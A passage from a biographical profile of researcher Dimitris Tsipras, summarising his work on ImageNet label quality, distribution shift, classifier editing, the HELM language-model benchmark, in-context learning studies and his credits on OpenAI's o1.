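Carlini and colleagues warn against following their longer checklist mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item and some of the strongest defenses, including the adversarial training of 2017, do not pass them all.

### ImageNet's labels

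A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models. The ImageNet benchmark has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, and the best reported error rate on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. Those scores assume that each image has one correct label.

ImageNet's creators found images by entering class names into search engines. They then showed crowd workers a grid of results and asked which images contained an object of that class, such as a whippet. The workers were told to ignore other objects and did not know the other classes, so they could easily accept a similar breed or a picture in which the dog was a minor detail.

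Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, labeled 10,000 of the images again, ten from each class:

1. They pooled the ImageNet label with the top five guesses of ten different models, which gave about 14 possible labels per image.
2. Workers judged each label separately, as in the original procedure. Usually fewer than five labels per image won wide agreement.
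3. Other workers saw those labels together, picked one for each distinct object, and marked which object was the main one.

They found 2,156 images, or about 22%, with objects from more than one class. For 650 of these, most workers chose a main object that did not match the ImageNet label. Models scored roughly 10 percentage points lower on images with several objects, but the gap almost vanished when the label of any object in the image counted as correct, which means many of the apparent errors were valid answers.

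The problem with the 650 images is different, because models often gave the official label even where people saw something else as the main object. For example, in pictures labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, workers often named the military uniform below it instead. The models had probably learned that ImageNet pictures labeled "pickelhaube" often include a uniform, while those labeled "military uniform" rarely include the helmet. Learning this raises their scores but may not help them with other photographs.

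Crowd workers accepted the best models' predictions almost as often as ImageNet's own labels. Tsipras and colleagues concluded that non-experts might no longer be able to tell real progress from better imitation of the dataset's quirks. A month later, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues reported in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) that recent models had improved much less when scored on new, more carefully collected labels than on the original ones. They were more hopeful about the benchmark because their labels had fixed most of the errors.

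### Why scores fell on ImageNet-v2

Another way to check a benchmark is to build a second test set by the same procedure. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar did this in 2019, and models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, ImageNet-v2. Schmidt had worked with Tsipras on adversarial training. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, including Tsipras as fourth of six authors, traced most of the drop to how Recht's team had chosen the images.

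Recht's team wanted the new images to be as easy to recognize as the old ones. They measured this by selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that an image shows its label, and picked new images with matching frequencies. But they had only about ten workers per image, so each measurement was noisy.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. Suppose one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads each time, about one in a thousand. The two groups look identical on those ten flips, but the fair coins will average five heads on the next ten. Similarly, a new image's high score was more likely to be due to chance than the same score for an ImageNet image, because the new candidates were worse on average.

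When the team asked 40 workers about each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. In the original measurements, ImageNet-v2's had been slightly higher, at 73% compared with 71%. Adjusting for the new frequencies cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Correcting for the noise that remained even with 40 workers reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, so the bias explains about 8 of the 11.7 points.

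Some of the rest may come from differences between workers, which the correction does not model. The original data also support the explanation, because using five workers per image instead of ten to choose the new set widened the gap from 12 to 14 points.

### Unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. ImageNet-v2 showed how hard this is to study when collecting new data introduces other differences. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) avoided this problem by creating the shift within ImageNet. They grouped its classes into broader ones, such as "dog", then split the breeds at random between training and testing, so a model might train on poodles and terriers and be tested on Dalmatians. This method keeps the task the same and lets researchers know exactly what has changed.

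ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that doesn't group things by appearance alone. For example, it groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". The three therefore rearranged the hierarchy by how things look and made four tasks from it. One of them, Living-17, has 17 broad classes, such as "ape" and "bear", each containing four ImageNet classes.

In most cases, the models' accuracy fell by more than 30 points on the unfamiliar kinds. People were shown two unnamed groups of images and asked to sort new images between them, and they did almost as well with unfamiliar kinds as with familiar ones. On the same test, the best model did better than people on familiar kinds but worse on unfamiliar ones.

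With adversarial training and other robustness methods, models kept only a few percentage points more of their accuracy on the new kinds. But when the team retrained just the final layer on those kinds, adversarially trained networks recovered especially well, and on Living-17 they came close to their original accuracy. Much of what these networks had learned was useful for the new animals, but the original final layer had not been using it well.

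### Editing a classifier

The usual remedy for such failures is to collect more data and keep training. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, changed the network's weights directly, with a single example. One of their cases is a classifier that makes mistakes on vehicles in snow:

1. Take an ImageNet photograph of a police van and mark the road in it.
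2. Make a copy in which snow texture covers the road.
3. Choose a layer of the network. Record what it receives for the snowy road (the "key") and what it outputs for the ordinary road (the "value").
4. Change the layer's weights so that the snowy key produces the ordinary value.

For a simple layer with weight matrix *W*, the last step is to find a new matrix *W*′ such that *W*′*k* = *v*, where *k* is the key and *v* is the value. Suppose *W* leaves every vector unchanged, (1, 0) stands for ordinary road, and (0, 1) stands for snowy road. A *W*′ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) turns both vectors into (1, 0), so later layers receive the vector for ordinary road either way. In a real network, the vectors for different concepts overlap, so the method is designed to disturb other concepts as little as possible. David Bau and others first developed the method for image generators.

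The edited network made fewer errors on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow. Ordinary further training on the same example did not help. The edit risked harming classes for which snow is a useful clue, such as "ski". On the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer images classified correctly.

### The Athens talk and the thesis

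On February 22, 2021, Tsipras gave a talk at his old university, NTUA. The seminar page of Corelab, a research group there, lists it as "Robust Machine Learning: The Worst-Case and Beyond". He submitted his doctoral thesis, *Learning Through the Lens of Robustness*, on September 21 that year.

The thesis has the same two parts as the talk's title. In the abstract, Tsipras asks how to build models reliable enough for real-world use, and starts with small worst-case changes to the input. He argues that adversarially trained models have more human-like features, which make them useful for other purposes too. He then turns to problems that arise without an attacker, including the shifts studied in *BREEDS*, and to ways of fixing them, including editing classifiers and steering models toward features that still work in new environments. The work on steering is probably what he, Saachi Jain and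 Mądry posted a month later as *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, which dblp lists. He doesn't mention batch normalization or reinforcement learning in the abstract.

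## What did he do at Stanford and at OpenAI?

After his doctorate, Tsipras moved from image classifiers to language models. At Stanford he worked on HELM, a large benchmark for these models, and on a small, controlled study of how they learn from examples. He then went to OpenAI, where he worked on the reasoning model o1.

Few records describe his post at Stanford. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) listed a Stanford address for him in August 2022. The other authors were Percy Liang and Gregory Valiant, an associate professor who works on algorithms and learning (Stanford University, *Gregory Valiant*). Tsipras's funding came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and partly from a National Science Foundation award that also supported Valiant. Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $330,792 over three years to Stanford for his early-career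 research on adversarial robustness, which the funder described "as a means to improve AI safety".

HELM connects him to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which Liang directs. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. CRFM's *About Us* page describes a group of faculty, students, researchers and engineers from more than ten departments. All this fits a postdoctoral position with Liang and Valiant, but neither the papers nor the grant page gives his job title or the dates he arrived and left.

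### HELM

In 2022, developers of language models mostly chose their own tests. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) collected the published results and found that the average model had scores on only about three of the 16 tasks they considered central (17.9%). The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no dataset in common. Even when developers used the same dataset, they had often tested their models in different ways.

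HELM is a grid. Each row is a scenario, meaning a task in a particular domain and language, such as answering English questions about the plots of books and films. Each column is something to measure:

- **Accuracy:** how often the answers are right.
- **Calibration:** whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right.
- **Robustness:** whether answers stay right when the input contains typing errors and similar changes.
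- **Fairness:** whether they stay right when the dialect, or the gender or race that a name suggests, changes.
- **Bias:** whether the generated text favors some groups or repeats stereotypes.
- **Toxicity:** how often the generated text is abusive.
- **Efficiency:** how much time and computing power the model needs.

The grid of 16 core scenarios and seven metrics has 112 cells, and the team could fill 98. They added 26 narrower scenarios on subjects such as reasoning, copyright and disinformation. They then tested 30 models from 12 organizations, using the same prompts for each, usually with five solved examples before the question. This raised the average share of core scenarios on which a model had been tested from 17.9% to 96.0%. The 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones.

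Tsipras is fourth of the paper's 50 authors, after three lead authors, and one of six "major contributors". According to the paper's unusually detailed statement of who did what, he led the ten-person robustness team, which included Santurkar, in designing, implementing and analyzing its tests. He also worked on the core software, led the implementation of many core scenarios and made all the plots.

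The robustness test changes each input in four ways:

1. Put everything in lower case.
2. Contract phrases where possible, so "it is" becomes "it's".
3. Misspell each word with a probability of 10%, if the program knows a common misspelling of it.
4. Replace each space with one to three spaces.

HELM might change "It is the capital of France" to "it's  teh capital   of france". This is a much milder test than the worst-case attacks in his MIT papers, because the changes are random and follow a fixed procedure. HELM can't use attacks like PGD, which need the model's gradients, because it treats every model as a black box that takes in text and returns text.

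Even so, some scores fell sharply. Microsoft and NVIDIA's 530-billion-parameter model was the third most accurate on the questions about plots, at 72.6%, but scored only 38.9% under these changes. When Meta's OPT judged whether online comments were toxic, its accuracy was about the same for comments mentioning Black people (51.3%) and White people (50.8%), both close to guessing. With the changes, it fell to 8.8% for the first group and 24.3% for the second, a difference that a benchmark measuring only accuracy would have missed.

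Overall, the more accurate models were also more robust. This is compatible with the tradeoff Tsipras had described in image classifiers, because his proof concerned an attacker who can reverse the patterns a model relies on, and typing errors rarely do that. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since a model that gets the original question wrong can hardly count as robust on it.

The team also used contrast sets, in which people edit a text slightly so that the correct answer changes, for example by making a favorable film review unfavorable. GLM, one of the most accurate models on film reviews, lost more than 8% in accuracy on this test, though ordinary typing errors had made little difference to most models.

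Of the models tested, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first in accuracy, robustness and fairness. An Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters was in the top three on all three measures, despite being less than a tenth the size of the Microsoft and NVIDIA model. Both text-davinci-002 and the Anthropic model had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. But on a test of social bias, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common prejudices.

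The most awkward finding for a standardized benchmark was that scores depended heavily on the format of the question. OPT scored 79.1% on a multiple-choice test when it judged each answer separately, but 30.2% when all the choices appeared in one prompt. The best format also differed between models. Using the same format for all models makes their scores comparable but can favor some of them, and Liang and colleagues called this a fundamental challenge.

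Another objection is that HELM's questions and answers are public, so a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and get a high score without any general ability. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) examines this risk using "cheating" models trained on the test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. Liang and colleagues had already conceded that they did not know how far such contamination affected their results, and they published the evidence they had. They also released every prompt and response so that others could check the scores. The objection still holds, because these records make errors in the testing easier to find but don't show what data a developer used for training.

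The team planned HELM as a "living benchmark" and kept adding models well beyond the first 30. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024), which reuses results from existing benchmarks, lists HELM results for models as recent as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5. Researchers were still using HELM Lite for experiments in July 2025. The 2022 scores are now mainly of historical interest because all the models tested are long out of date.

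### Learning from examples in a prompt

HELM's prompts rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to do a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. A language model shown that *maison* means "house" and *chat* means "cat" can translate *chien* as "dog". But it may have learned French during training and need the examples only to recognize what the user wants. Tsipras, his Stanford colleague Shivam Garg and others asked whether a model can use examples to learn something it had not learned during training. Tsipras and Garg contributed equally to the study.

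They avoided text altogether and trained a small model from scratch on random mathematical functions:

1. Draw a list of 20 random weights, *w*. The function multiplies each of an input's 20 coordinates by the matching weight and adds up the results, so *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x*.
2. Draw random inputs and compute their outputs.
3. Arrange them as a prompt: *x*₁, *f*(*x*₁), *x*₂, *f*(*x*₂), and so on.
4. Have the model predict each output from everything before it in the prompt.
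5. Adjust the model to reduce its squared error, then start again with a new function.

In symbols, if *P*ⁱ is the prompt up to and including the input *x*ᵢ₊₁, training looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of **E** [ (1/(*k*+1)) Σ ( *M*_θ(*P*ⁱ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ₊₁) )² ]

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k*, and **E** is the average over random prompts. The model never receives *w*, so it has to work out the function from the examples.

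For example, suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the hidden weights are (2, −1). The input (1, 0) then gives 2, and (0, 1) gives −1. These two examples determine both weights, so (3, 2) must give 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. With only the first example, the second weight could be anything. The standard method, least squares, then picks the smallest weights that fit, (2, 0), and predicts 6 for (3, 2).

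The model was a transformer, the design behind most large language models, with 9.5 million parameters. The team trained it on 32 million prompts, each with its own function. They began with functions of five coordinates and added one more every 2,000 steps. When the functions had 50 coordinates, a model trained without this gradual start had learned almost nothing after 500,000 steps.

Least squares is the best possible method for this problem, and with 20 examples it makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Memory can't explain this, because using the closest of the 32 million weight lists from its training would have given an error of around 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 different weight lists did almost as well, even though the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.5.

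The team then tested the model under distribution shift, using prompts unlike those in its training. These are some of the results:

- **Noise.** When they added random errors to the example outputs, the model's error stayed close to that of least squares except when there were about 20 examples. It even had the same peak near that point, where least squares fits the noise most closely.
- **A different region.** They gave each coordinate the same sign in all the examples, then drew the final input without that restriction. The error was 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40. The paper describes the model as unaffected, though these errors are about three and seven times the usual ones. They are still far too small for a method that just copies the nearest example.
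- **Uneven inputs.** When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the model matched least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving.
- **Larger or smaller inputs.** Tripling the inputs raised the error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58, and dividing them by three raised it to 0.30.

The last result is the clearest sign that the model had not learned least squares exactly, since least squares still makes no error when the inputs change size. The model had learned a good approximation for inputs of roughly the size it trained on. Larger transformers were usually more accurate under these shifts.

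Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on three harder kinds of function, again with 20 coordinates. The errors below are on the same scale:

| Kind of function | Examples | Transformer | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with only 3 nonzero weights | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Two-layer neural network | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training a similar network) |
| Decision tree with four levels | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |

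The transformer had a much lower error on decision trees than XGBoost, a widely used program for learning them. But it had already trained on millions of trees from the same random source, while XGBoost had only the 100 examples. The trees depend only on whether each coordinate is positive or negative, and when the team gave XGBoost just the signs, its error fell to 0.31. The transformer was still well ahead, so it had learned a better method for this kind of tree, but not necessarily for trees in general.

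The study did not determine which method the model uses internally. Later in 2022, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues proved that transformers can carry out gradient descent and a variant of least squares on linear problems, and they found traces of the estimated weights in the later layers of trained models. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that one simplified transformer layer can perform a step of gradient descent on the examples, and that small models trained on such problems often behave this way. Because these results are about small models and simple regression problems, they do not establish that large language models learn from ordinary text prompts in the same way. Garg and colleagues also left that question open.

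### OpenAI

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On its credits page for o1, OpenAI lists Tsipras under "Reasoning Research" as one of 47 core contributors, who rank below the 21 "foundational contributors" and above the ordinary contributors. He is also an author of the system cards for o1 and for GPT-4o, a slightly earlier model. A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

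These credits show that he worked on the models and that OpenAI considered his part in o1 substantial. Unlike HELM's statement, they do not specify what he did. The names are in alphabetical order, so their position does not indicate how much each person contributed, and the system cards' author lists are too long to show who wrote or tested what.

OpenAI does not list Tsipras in any of the groups that worked on o1's safety. It credits some people for both safety and other work on the model, such as Eric Wallace, who was a core contributor and a safety lead. Tsipras's absence from the safety groups therefore suggests that safety testing was not a main part of his work on o1. It does not rule out that he worked on safety elsewhere at OpenAI, or that his research on reasoning was useful for safety.

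The same page lists several of his earlier colleagues. Santurkar is also a core contributor. Saachi Jain, who wrote a paper with Tsipras and Mądry at MIT, is a contributor and a safety lead, and Mądry is in the leadership groups for research and for safety. Hongyu Ren and Ananya Kumar, who co-wrote HELM, are listed as a foundational contributor and a core contributor, respectively.

The last firm record of Tsipras at OpenAI is the o1 system card of December 2024. It is also the latest work listed for him on csauthors.net, which catalogs computer science papers by author. He may still work at OpenAI, but the credit alone is weak evidence of that. By July 2026 Kumar and another core contributor, Ashvin Nair, had moved to Meta, Brydon Eastman was at Thinking Machines, and Max Schwarzer, a foundational contributor, was at Anthropic.

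### Public statements on AI risk

Tsipras has no known interviews, posts or signatures on AI risk or governance. The closest is a 2020 Meta Research fellowship profile from his time at MIT, which gives his overall aim as machine learning systems "robust and reliable enough for real-world deployment". This technical aim doesn't indicate his views on the dangers of advanced AI or on regulation.

Tsipras was not among the named signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of AI companies, on the day it was released, July 28, 2026. The statement asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing down AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A GitHub user's copy of the list from that day has 1,134 entries, 330 of them from OpenAI, and 867 of the signatories gave their names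 (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

Tsipras could still have signed, since another 267 people on that list were anonymous and the total had reached 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August. Not signing would not show that he disagreed. Jain, by then OpenAI's head of safety, and Kumar both signed under their own names, but their signatures are not evidence of his views.
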